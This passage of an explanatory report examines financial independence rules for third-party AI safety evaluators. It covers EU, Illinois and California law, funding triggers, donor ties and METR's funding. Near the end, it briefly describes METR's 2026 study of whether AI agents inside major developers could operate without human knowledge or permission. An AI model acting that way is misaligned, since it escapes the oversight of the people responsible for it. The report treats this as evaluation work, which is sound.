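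In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers that sign it agree to use independent external evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the Code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which concern the quality of the test. The Code also sets a general standard of independence, but it doesn't list forbidden gifts or investments.

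A developer can use the Code to show that it meets its binding duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. Signing is optional, but a signatory that ignored the requirement for external evaluators would need another way to show that it had met those duties.

### Illinois

Illinois has the clearest ban of any of these AI laws. The state's House passed the bill 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*). Among the frontier AI laws of Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois's requires independent audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

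The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires "large frontier developers" to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The rest of the Act starts to take effect on 1 January 2027.

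A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The developer may pay the auditor for its services, but no payment may depend on the audit's result. This condition covers "any payment", so a developer that promised to sponsor the auditor's conference in return for a good report would break the law.

#### What counts as a financial interest?

The Act doesn't define the term. A developer's investment in the auditor clearly counts, and so do the auditor's shares in the developer. A loan probably counts too, because the lender wants to be repaid. A grant that the developer has paid in full probably doesn't, since neither side owns or owes anything afterwards. A three-year grant with two payments still to come might count, and so might a large consulting contract.

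The Act also doesn't distinguish direct interests from indirect ones or exempt small holdings. Read literally, it would bar an auditor from auditing Google if the auditor kept its savings in an index fund that held Alphabet shares. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, but an auditor can't rely on that when choosing investments.

The ban may be too narrow in other places. It mentions the developer and the auditor but not their affiliates, although the Act defines that word elsewhere. A developer's parent company could therefore argue that it may invest in the auditor. The ban also applies when one party "has" an interest, so an auditor that sold its shares in the developer could apparently accept the job the next day.

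The Act relies on disclosure to address conflicts of interest among the auditor's staff. The audit report must list everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts, and describe how the auditor manages conflicts. The report would have to list a lead auditor who owned $500,000 of the developer's shares, but the wording of the ban wouldn't clearly keep her off the audit.

The Act bans payments that depend on the result but otherwise has no clause on gifts, hospitality or sponsorship. It does require auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which a court could read as including the limits on gifts that accountants already follow. The court could also decide that those standards were written for company accounts and don't apply to AI safety, where evaluators have only begun to write their own.

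#### Who would notice a breach?

The developer must publish the audit report and a summary of its findings within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it generally has to describe and justify what it removed. The developer would struggle to claim an auditor's shareholding as its own trade secret, so readers will probably learn about it, which Apollo's published clauses don't guarantee.

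Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer, which must have an independent audit, pays the penalty. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that hides a conflict of interest. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, and the embarrassment of a rejected audit might cost it more.

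#### Auditors and evaluators

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. It doesn't have to include new tests of a model. A developer must also publish how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model. But the ban on financial interests doesn't apply to those evaluators.

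Under the Act, a developer could buy 20% of an organisation that tests its models for biological risks, as long as it hired a different organisation for the annual audit. The auditor might mention the investment when reviewing the developer's procedures, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to. An evaluator that hopes to win audit contracts in Illinois has more reason to be careful about accepting investments, because an investment from a developer would bar it from auditing that developer.

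### California

California approved two AI audit laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 creates an official designation for organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who carries out certain audits.

#### SB 813 and the official designation

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028, and the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets out what those criteria must take into account.

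An organisation may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. This price limit is similar to Apollo's "fair market value" standard. The agency must also consider whether the organisation manages its conflicts of interest and prevents financial relationships from affecting its judgement. The Act doesn't specifically ban investments, gifts or consulting.

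An organisation must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The requirement doesn't explicitly cover financial dependence, so an evaluator that received 90% of its income from one developer might still qualify if the agency thought it managed the conflict well. The agency could still write stricter criteria. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts, so developers will have some say in the rules for their assessors.

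Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on funding changes relevant to its independence. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest and false statements. Losing the designation would hurt an organisation whose clients valued that status, but it could still offer other kinds of evaluation.

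Earlier drafts would have given the designation more legal weight. One version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules. In lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, it would also have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong motive to find a lenient certifier. Under the final Act, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

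#### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a research group could still test a model's abilities without registering.

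A registered auditor may not carry out an audit if any financial, business, employment or other tie to the company could reasonably be expected to compromise the auditor's independence. This rule is broader than the Illinois ban, because it clearly includes business relationships and could cover gifts and sponsorships, but it is also less definite. If a developer bought half of the auditor, the rule would obviously bar the audit, but whether a $50,000 sponsorship would do so depends on what the agency considers reasonable. The agency can adopt regulations, so it could set clearer limits before the register opens.

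Auditors may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with a company while they are taking part in its audit. A previous, stricter version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final summary includes neither limit, so an auditor could apparently start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends, provided that the earlier relationship didn't already impair their independence.

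At an earlier stage of the bill, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405* analysis recorded no opponents, though the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly. The committee's amendments tightened the limits on movement between auditors and the companies they audit, but later amendments loosened them.

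Anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the Act's independence standards, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them. A large accounting firm and a small AI evaluator could therefore perform similar audits under different rules on gifts and shareholdings.

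The limits in the Illinois and California laws do not yet apply to any AI audit. In autumn 2026, evaluators working inside American developers follow their contracts and their own policies.

### The White House accord and government guidance

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for an external auditor, meaning one separate from the developer, but such an auditor could still own the developer's shares or depend on its grants. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is more specific about ownership and other business ties.

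Government AI institutes have given evaluators far more advice about running tests than about conflicts of interest. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated evaluations, in which a program grades the model's answers. It explains how to choose, run and debug tests but sets no rules on gifts, funding or shareholdings. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is probably the stage a financial tie is most likely to affect.

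Some of the Network's technical advice would still make bias harder. It recommends that evaluators record their plans before they receive the model and keep full logs of each test. An evaluator that had promised 32 attempts could then not quietly stop after five, but it could understate a worrying result.

A separate post by ISED, a Canadian member of the Network, advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, says this lets readers judge possible bias and decide whether they need further independent tests. METR's statement about free tokens fits this advice. But the post doesn't specify which ties to disclose or whether to give their value, and it doesn't ban any.

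### Binding rules and voluntary ones

The table separates specific bans from general duties. A dash means that the rules described above contain nothing for that column.

| Rule | Specific bans | General duties | Enforcement and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | | | |
| SEC Rule 2-01 | Direct and material indirect interests in the client; the client's investments in the auditor; joint business | Impartial in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor | SEC; in force |
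| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Listed non-audit services; audits of a client whose senior executive worked on its audit in the past year | — | SEC and the audit regulator it oversees; in force |
| IESBA code, where countries adopt it | Gifts that are more than trivial; direct and material indirect interests; close business relationships | Independence in fact and in appearance | National regulators and professional bodies; in force |
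| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Work on high-risk AI systems; consultancy that conflicts with independence | Independence from the company and its competitors | National authorities; since August 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Financial interests in either direction; pay that depends on the result | An independent audit; disclosure of staff conflicts | Attorney General; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813, for organisations that want the designation | Pay that depends on the result | Managing conflicts; no operational or management dependence | Government Operations Agency; criteria due by January 2028 |
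| California AB 1405 | Seeking or accepting a job with the company during its audit | No tie reasonably expected to impair independence | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General; from January 2029 |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| EU Code of Practice | — | Independent external evaluators | European Commission enforces the related duties in the AI Act; published July 2025 |
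| White House accord | — | External auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty; signed September 2026 |
| ISED's guidance | — | Disclosure of the evaluator's relationship with the developer | None |

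## How can a limit apply to a developer not yet under assessment?

If a ban starts only when the evaluation contract is signed, a developer can get around it by giving money earlier, for example through a three-year grant made two months before. The developer may not intend to evade the ban, since a company may sponsor evaluators one year and hire one the next because it cares about AI safety.

The hope of future money can also influence an evaluator that has never received any. Suppose that a developer might offer a $600,000 grant after the evaluation, with a 40% chance if the report is favourable and a 10% chance if it is adverse. An adverse finding would then cost the evaluator, on average:

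(0.40 − 0.10) × $600,000 = $180,000

The renewable grant in the earlier example put the same amount at stake. Losing an existing grant would probably hurt the evaluator more, since it may have hired people with the money, but an evaluator that has never been paid still has the incentive.

A limit needs a trigger that determines when it starts to apply to a developer. The trigger could be a signed contract, active negotiation, a reasonable expectation of an evaluation, or the developer's membership in a class, such as frontier developers.

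### A signed contract

Signing a contract is the easiest trigger to prove, because anyone with access to the evaluator's records can compare the signing date with the dates of payments. But the evaluator and the developer can choose when the limit starts by choosing when to sign. They can arrange payments before signing, or begin work informally and sign later.

Some evaluations have no contract. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's description of informal tests it had piloted with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The companies had provided computing credits, but METR didn't yet have formal arrangements with them, so a ban that began with a contract wouldn't have applied to them. METR also assessed DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement, and such a ban wouldn't have applied to those developers either.

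A contract-based ban also doesn't apply between contracts, so it wouldn't cover the free access for general research that METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, describes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*.

### Active negotiation

A ban that starts when negotiations begin covers the weeks when a developer has an obvious reason to be generous. The evaluator has to decide when a conversation becomes a negotiation. A workable test would be whether either side has sent a message proposing a particular evaluation, which emails or a draft contract could prove. A developer could still pay the evaluator before sending that message, or propose the evaluation in person and leave no record.

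Confidentiality makes this trigger harder to apply. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover funding and relationships with developers as well as technical information. When METR works on an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer it belongs to. This secrecy is sensible, but at an evaluator with similar rules, an employee could accept a sponsorship without knowing that a colleague was negotiating with the sponsor. To prevent this, at least one senior person would have to know about the negotiations and approve every payment.

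Refusing money could also reveal the negotiation. If an evaluator accepted a developer's sponsorship last year and turns it down this year, the developer's competitors may guess that the two are negotiating an assessment.

### A reasonable expectation

Apollo Research refuses grants and investments from organisations for which it "expect[s] to run" evaluations. The published policy doesn't define the phrase, so Apollo decides which organisations it covers. An evaluator with the same rule could avoid it by not considering carefully which developers it might assess next year. A stricter rule would apply whenever an informed outsider, after reading the evaluator's plans and past reports, would think an evaluation likely.

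METR doesn't need this test because it takes no company money, but its documents show what the evidence could look like. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to work with AI companies on periodic assessments of the risk of losing control of AI systems. Three months later, METR began one with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one of these companies had offered to sponsor a METR workshop in December 2025, METR could hardly have said that it didn't expect to assess leading developers.

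Past work with a developer is also good evidence that an evaluator will be asked to assess it again. METR reviewed parts of the risk reports that Anthropic issued in February and August 2026, so it would be reasonable to expect Anthropic to ask METR to review the next one.

An evaluator could evade an outsider's test by keeping its plans vague or unwritten. Even if an evaluator honestly estimates a 30% chance of testing a start-up within two years, people could disagree about whether that counts as expecting to. A rule could remove some of the doubt by presuming that an evaluator expects to assess any developer it has assessed in the past two years or named in a work plan. The evaluator could then accept money from that developer only after recording why it no longer expected to assess it.

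### Membership of a class

METR refuses money from AI companies in general, so it doesn't have to predict which ones it will assess. A fundraiser can apply such a rule without knowing about confidential negotiations, and refusing a company's money doesn't reveal whether an assessment is being negotiated. Compliance can be checked by comparing a list of AI companies with a record of payments.

Whoever writes the list of covered developers has most of the power over whom the limit affects. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. An evaluator that used this definition would have to measure performance to know whose money it could take, and might be tempted to skew the results so that it could take more. The list could instead cover every company with a published frontier safety policy. METR keeps a collection of these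 policies that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But a company could then stay off the list by not publishing a policy. If the list used the $500 million revenue threshold in the Illinois Act, it would leave out a small company with a very capable model.

A developer could also evade a ban on a class of developers by paying through an investor or a friendly foundation, or by giving the money before it became part of that class.

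### A sponsorship in January

Suppose a small AI company pays $40,000 on 15 January to sponsor an evaluator's workshop. The company sells software built on other developers' models and has never released a frontier model. The evaluator spends the money on a venue and speakers' travel. On 10 June the company releases a frontier model. On 7 September it asks for an evaluation, and the two sign a contract on 1 October.

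| Trigger | Date from which it bans new money | Does it ban the January payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract | 1 October | No |
| Active negotiation | 7 September | No |
| Reasonable expectation | When the evaluator has reason to expect the work, and by 7 September at the latest | Only if the evaluator had reason to expect the work in January |
| Class: frontier developers | 10 June | No |
| Class: all AI companies | Before 15 January | Yes |

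Under the expectation trigger, the result depends on what the evaluator knew. If the company mentioned in January that it was training a frontier model, an evaluator that tests most such models should have refused the money. If the company kept its plans secret, the evaluator did nothing wrong, and the expectation might begin in June, when the release made an evaluation likely.

The ban on frontier developers' money would not have covered the January payment, because the company wasn't yet a frontier developer. Only the ban on money from all AI companies would certainly have stopped it. Any of the narrower rules therefore needs a look-back period, such as the 12 months before signing, and a procedure for handling money received during it. Financial auditors are already subject to a similar rule, since their duty of independence can start months before they are hired.

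With a 12-month look-back, the evaluator in the example has a problem when the request arrives in September. It could:

- **Return the money.** The evaluator repays $40,000 from other funds before signing. If its income is $5 million a year, this costs it 0.8% of that. It must also make sure that the company doesn't add the same $40,000 to the evaluation fee.
- **Wait.** The 12 months end on 15 January, three and a half months after the planned signing date. The model has been on sale since June, so its users would go without the evaluation for longer.
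- **Decline the work.** This is reasonable if another evaluator can do it, but there may not be one with the right skills.
- **Disclose the payment and carry on.** This costs almost nothing, but the evaluator keeps the money.

It seems best for the evaluator to return the money and mention the sponsorship in the report. Although the sum is small, readers might like to know that the company chose an evaluator whose workshop it had sponsored. The evaluator could make repayment easier by putting a repayment clause in the sponsorship agreement in January.

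If the company had invested a larger sum in January, such as $4 million, the evaluator probably couldn't buy back the shares by October and should decline the work.

### Investors and donors

A rule that names only developers can miss people and companies that profit when a developer does well. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and most bans on developers as a class would cover it because it also trains its own models. A venture capital fund with a large stake in Anthropic trains no models, so the same bans might let it sponsor an evaluator.

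A rule could treat any company that owns more than, say, 5% of a developer as if it were the developer. This would cover investors with real influence but miss some with a strong financial motive. A 1% stake in a trillion-dollar developer is worth $10 billion, which might be most of a private investor's wealth. The rule could therefore also cover donors with a large share of their wealth tied to the developer.

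#### Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is an investor in an AI developer and also supports evaluators. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million at a $623 million valuation, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). The whole round therefore bought at most about a fifth of the company. The size of Tallinn's stake isn't public, but he told the newspaper's partner foundME that several later rounds had considerably diluted it.

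Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the Nasdaq at a price that could value it at about $1.4 trillion, which would make even a 0.1% stake worth about $1.4 billion. Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* reports that Tallinn's investment may be worth tens of billions of dollars, depending on how much his stake has been diluted and whether he has sold any shares.

Tallinn, an early Anthropic investor, gave Epoch AI $600,000 in January 2025 through a donor-advised fund. Epoch also received $646,000 in 2026 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn does much of his giving. METR lists the same fund's recommendations among its sources of support. METR's rules therefore bar a junior Anthropic engineer from donating $100 but allow support from a fund that distributes Tallinn's money.

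There is no evidence here that Tallinn has tried to influence either organisation. He has spent years warning that AI could destroy humanity and has helped to found organisations that study such dangers, so he presumably wants evaluators to find problems. A damaging report on Anthropic might cost him money but still be the kind of work he hoped to fund. His donation to Epoch was also small compared with the $8.5 million that Coefficient Giving gave it three months later.

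But Coefficient Giving has a similar tie, because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic. A philanthropic funder that trains no models can still get its money from someone who owns part of a company that does.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical newsletter article, claims that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that scores twelve AI companies on their safety practices, and that he is an observer on Anthropic's board. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is well documented, but both claims need confirmation from SaferAI and Anthropic. The article also reports that Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's scores, which could suggest favoritism. However, SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Neither fact shows whether SaferAI would have scored Anthropic differently with another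 funder.

The essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that a funder has captured an organisation once the money weakens its ability to publish findings that threaten the funder's interests. By this test, an organisation can be captured even if it has no such findings and the funder is behaving well. The essay applies the argument to AI safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic shares.

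This is a demanding standard, and an evaluator that avoided every donor with AI investments might have few left. A more practical rule would be based on the share of the evaluator's income that comes from people with large stakes in the same developer. If they provide 3%, the evaluator can risk annoying them, but if they provide 60%, it probably can't, even if no single donor gives much. To calculate this share, the evaluator would have to ask its major donors about their holdings and ask pooled funds where their money comes from.

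### Former employees and index funds

Some evaluators' staff already own shares in a developer when they join. Brundage and colleagues say that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess, but a footnote allows auditors other than the lead to take part if they disclose their shares. The lead should still own no shares directly and should disclose any indirect conflicts. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding everyone who owns such shares could leave too few auditors, because many people with the right expertise own them.

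Apollo is stricter and recuses anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation in question. Under Brundage and colleagues' approach, a former employee with $500,000 of the developer's shares could still test its monitoring system and recommend a conclusion to the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while a subcontractor does the real work, and say that requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings may help.

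Brundage and colleagues note that former employees of private companies find it difficult to sell their shares at short notice, so a limit that takes effect close to the start of the work is particularly awkward for them. A ban that began when the contract was signed might give them two weeks to complete a sale that takes two years. Evaluators therefore need to ask about shares when they hire someone, long before they know which developers that person will assess.

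Anthropic's planned stock market listing would make it easier for its former staff to sell their shares. Companies often stop employees from selling for some months after a listing, but an evaluator could reasonably require a sale after that. People with shares in developers that remain private would still have trouble selling them.

Once a developer is listed, index funds can also buy its shares. Brundage and colleagues count holdings through such funds as indirect, and suggest adapting existing guidance on investments to deal with them. A general exemption makes sense because the sums at stake are usually small. Suppose an evaluator's employee has $200,000 in a broad fund that has put 3% of its money into a developer, giving the employee a $6,000 interest in it. A report that cut the developer's share price by 5% would cost the employee $300, compared with $25,000 for a colleague who owned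 $500,000 of the shares directly.

The exemption should cover only broad funds. If a specialist AI fund had invested 30% of its money in the same developer, the employee's interest would be $60,000 and the loss would be $3,000.

### Asking for money after the evaluation

An evaluator might finish its report on a developer in March and apply to that developer for a grant in April. A ban that lasts only as long as the contract would no longer apply. Apollo's rule would apparently allow the grant too, if the evaluator doesn't expect to assess the developer again. But if the evaluator was already considering the application while it wrote the report, it had the same $180,000 at stake as in the example above.

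A waiting period could weaken this incentive, because the developer's gratitude may fade and its managers may change. Suppose that after a year the chance of a grant is 20% if the report was favourable and 10% if it was adverse. An adverse finding would then cost the evaluator only $60,000 on average. In the earlier example of a renewable grant, softening a report had an expected cost of $100,000 because it might be exposed. At that cost, softening would pay if the evaluator could apply at once, but not if it had to wait a year. The wait would need to be longer for a developer that holds grudges for longer.

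Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction. A similar waiting period could apply to money, but the rule would have to specify when an evaluation ends. The paper also proposes that audit conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when a developer alters a model's safeguards. An evaluator that still has to decide whether its conclusion holds hasn't finished the evaluation, so the waiting period should start only when that responsibility ends.

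Evaluators that assess the same developer repeatedly might never reach the end of a waiting period. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems, with no gap longer than about four and a half months. When assessments are this frequent, money received after one is also received before the next, and a ban on money from the whole class of developers is easier to apply. A waiting period is more useful for an evaluator that assesses a developer once and does not plan to assess it again.

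## What do strict limits cost, and what do they miss?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to raise funds elsewhere or do less work. It may also have to turn away researchers who own shares in those developers, or buy computing that the developers would have supplied free. But refusing the money removes only some of the pressure on its judgement, as METR found when it assessed four developers in early 2026.

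### The money turned down

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from donations, and spent $8.2 million, according to *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, ProPublica's summary of its tax filing. Anthropic's planned $1 billion for embedded evaluation comes to about $200 million a year. A developer could match everything METR spent in 2024 with about 4% of that yearly sum.

Government evaluators are better funded, but their budgets aren't growing. Britain's technology ministry (DSIT, 2025) put the UK AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. Inflation will reduce what that money can buy.

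In about 2025, METR wrote that its recruiting was "to some degree, constrained by our fundraising", especially because pay at AI companies was rising so fast. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main research programmes could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, which together would be nearly twice METR's total spending in 2024.

Donors have since promised METR about $71 million in six months, though some of that may be spread over several years. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, complained in September 2026 that it still couldn't hire enough researchers. A grant from a developer would therefore help METR less now than in 2025, but it could still make a big difference to a small evaluator that donors haven't heard of.

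### Too few qualified people

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. They estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues concluded that evaluators couldn't meet the demand if every frontier developer asked for the most thorough kind of audit at once.

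Many of the people who could fill the gap own shares in a developer. The effect of excluding them depends on how many there are. Suppose an evaluator has 18 researchers and wants to place teams of six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, inside two developers. It could still staff both teams after excluding four researchers because of their shares, but excluding seven would leave 11, enough for only one team.

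A strict rule also makes recruiting more expensive. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", but as a non-profit it has no shares to offer. In 2024 no employee listed in its tax filing earned more than about $275,000, including benefits and pay from related organisations. A researcher who joins from a developer gives up future shares, and a ban on shareholdings could force her to sell the ones she already has. If she owned $500,000 of shares in a private company and could sell them quickly only at a 20% discount, the rule would cost her $100,000. Some researchers would stay at the developer rather than accept that loss.

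The loss of experts is worst in narrow specialities. An evaluator can train a good programmer to run standard tests, but it can't quickly train someone to judge whether a model's advice would help a person make a nerve agent. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues would apply lighter rules to staff who don't lead the audit.

### What free tokens are worth

Evaluators rarely publish the computing cost of a single evaluation. The $600,000 that Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI for computing gives some idea of the scale.

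A rough calculation with invented figures shows how quickly the cost can rise. Suppose that an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks, lets it attempt each one ten times, and pays $10 per million tokens. If each attempt uses 2 million tokens, the evaluation costs:

200 × 10 × 2 × $10 = $40,000

Epoch's $600,000 grant would pay for 15 evaluations of this size. If the tasks are much longer and each attempt uses 50 million tokens, one evaluation costs $1 million, which is more than the whole grant and about 12% of what METR spent in 2024.

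By late 2025, the best models could complete many of the tasks in METR's test set, most of which take a person eight hours or less, so METR was building longer ones. Repeating a developer's own tests is also expensive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which presents the developers' view, notes that thorough replication takes substantial time and computing.

However, free use of the model under test counts as access, so a sensible limit would apply only to free tokens for other research. Even that limit could hurt evaluators, because they use such research to develop future tests, and few small organisations could afford it at full price.

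### New evaluators and rich donors

Strict limits are hardest on new evaluators. Suppose one needs $2 million for its first year, and two developers each offer it a $400,000 contract and a $600,000 grant. The table shows how much it would have to raise elsewhere under different rules.

| Rule | Accepted from developers | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | $2 million | Nothing |
| Fees but no grants, as at Apollo | $800,000 | $1.2 million |
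| No company money, as at METR | Nothing | $2 million |

An established organisation with well-known donors can operate under the strictest rule, but the rule may stop a new one from ever opening. The field then has fewer methods and fewer people to notice mistakes. A shortage of evaluators could also give developers in the EU an excuse to skip external evaluation, since the Code of Practice makes an exception for those that can't find a qualified evaluator.

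Growing demand may make donors less important. Apollo Research (2026) reported a quickly growing market for its research and evaluations when it announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. It also set up a separate team to build safety products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. Selling these products to ordinary businesses would make Apollo less dependent on evaluation fees, but selling them to developers would create other business with the companies it assesses, and its ban on grants and investments doesn't cover such sales.

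An evaluator that refuses developers' money can also end up relying on very few donors. Coefficient Giving accounts for about $47.8 million of the roughly $50.1 million in donations with published amounts on Epoch's list, or 96%. Its share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the list leaves out small donations and income from paid work. Still, Epoch's survival probably depends more on Coefficient Giving than on any developer on its client list.

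*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects to the overlapping ties among AI evaluators. It reports that the same people turn up at several of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, and that many of these organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they will do the most good and has long worried about AI. For example, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The chief executive of another organisation, Guidelight, had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and run the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), similar ties to effective altruism are used to attack some evaluators.

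Unlike a developer, a donor who fears AI has no reason to want a dangerous model to pass, and might even prefer an alarming report. But evaluators that share donors may also share assumptions about which risks matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated has little reason to trust an evaluator just because it refused OpenAI's money.

### Ten clients in a market of about five

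Other fields often limit how much of an assessor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues call revenue from a client "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. They report that the usual benchmark is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees.

An AI evaluator would struggle to stay below either figure. If all its clients paid the same, it would need at least ten to keep each at or below 10% of its fees, and at least seven to keep each at or below 15%.

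Few leading developers buy such work. Epoch AI lists four among its paid clients since 2024, namely Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. If clients paid equally, each would provide 25% of an evaluator's fees with four clients, 20% with five and nearly 17% with six. In practice, clients pay different amounts. If one developer paid twice as much as each of the others, the evaluator would need 13 clients in total to bring that developer's share below 15%.

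Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI might need a higher threshold. They also point out that an evaluator could reduce a developer's share of its income by serving other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. The evaluator would need to choose that other work carefully, because Brundage and colleagues also want a strict boundary between auditing a company and consulting for it. Testing diagnostic software for ten hospitals would be a better way to add income than advising one developer.

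#### When the evaluator also refuses grants

When an evaluator refuses a developer's grants, that developer's share of its income falls but usually remains too large. Suppose four developers each pay an evaluator $400,000 a year in fees, and one also gives it a $600,000 grant. That developer provides $1 million of the evaluator's $2.2 million income, or 45%. Without the grant, it would provide $400,000 of $1.6 million, or 25%.

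To bring each developer down to 10%, the evaluator needs a total income of $4 million. It therefore has to find this much from other sources:

$4 million − $1.6 million = $2.4 million

To meet the 15% benchmark, the evaluator would need about $1.1 million. Strictly, this money should come from other clients, because the usual benchmark counts only fees. In practice, a donation would also help, because the evaluator could then lose a developer's contract and still pay most of its staff.

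An evaluator that refuses developers' grants therefore needs independent donors, many smaller clients, or both. Without either, it still risks losing a quarter of its income under the ban, rather than 45%, whenever it upsets a developer. A director who would have to dismiss a quarter of the staff might not feel much freer to take that risk.

The benchmark also misses dependence on the industry as a whole. If each of the four developers gave the evaluator a $600,000 grant, each would still provide only 25% of its income. Although the evaluator would have no reason to favour any one developer, it would have a strong reason to avoid a conclusion that angered all four, such as that none of them should train larger models yet.

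Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. It's hard to see how an evaluator paid by only four developers could be financially independent of them. An embedded team would also struggle to be operationally independent, since it needs the developer's computers and permission to do its work.

### What a ban leaves in place

Under a ban on side arrangements, an evaluator still receives a fee from the developer and may hope to earn another. Brundage and colleagues observe that an auditor may also worry about losing access.

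Even an evaluator that takes no fee can face considerable pressure from developers, as METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude show. METR worked under confidentiality agreements, and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It later insisted that nobody should call these tests audits. Taking no fee also didn't get METR the access it needed for a proper evaluation. For example, OpenAI didn't let the testers train GPT-4 further or see the final version.

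#### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

By 2026 METR had won much better terms. Its Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March of that year and examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. Each also gave METR confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI.

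METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the confidential information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, correcting details or adding information.

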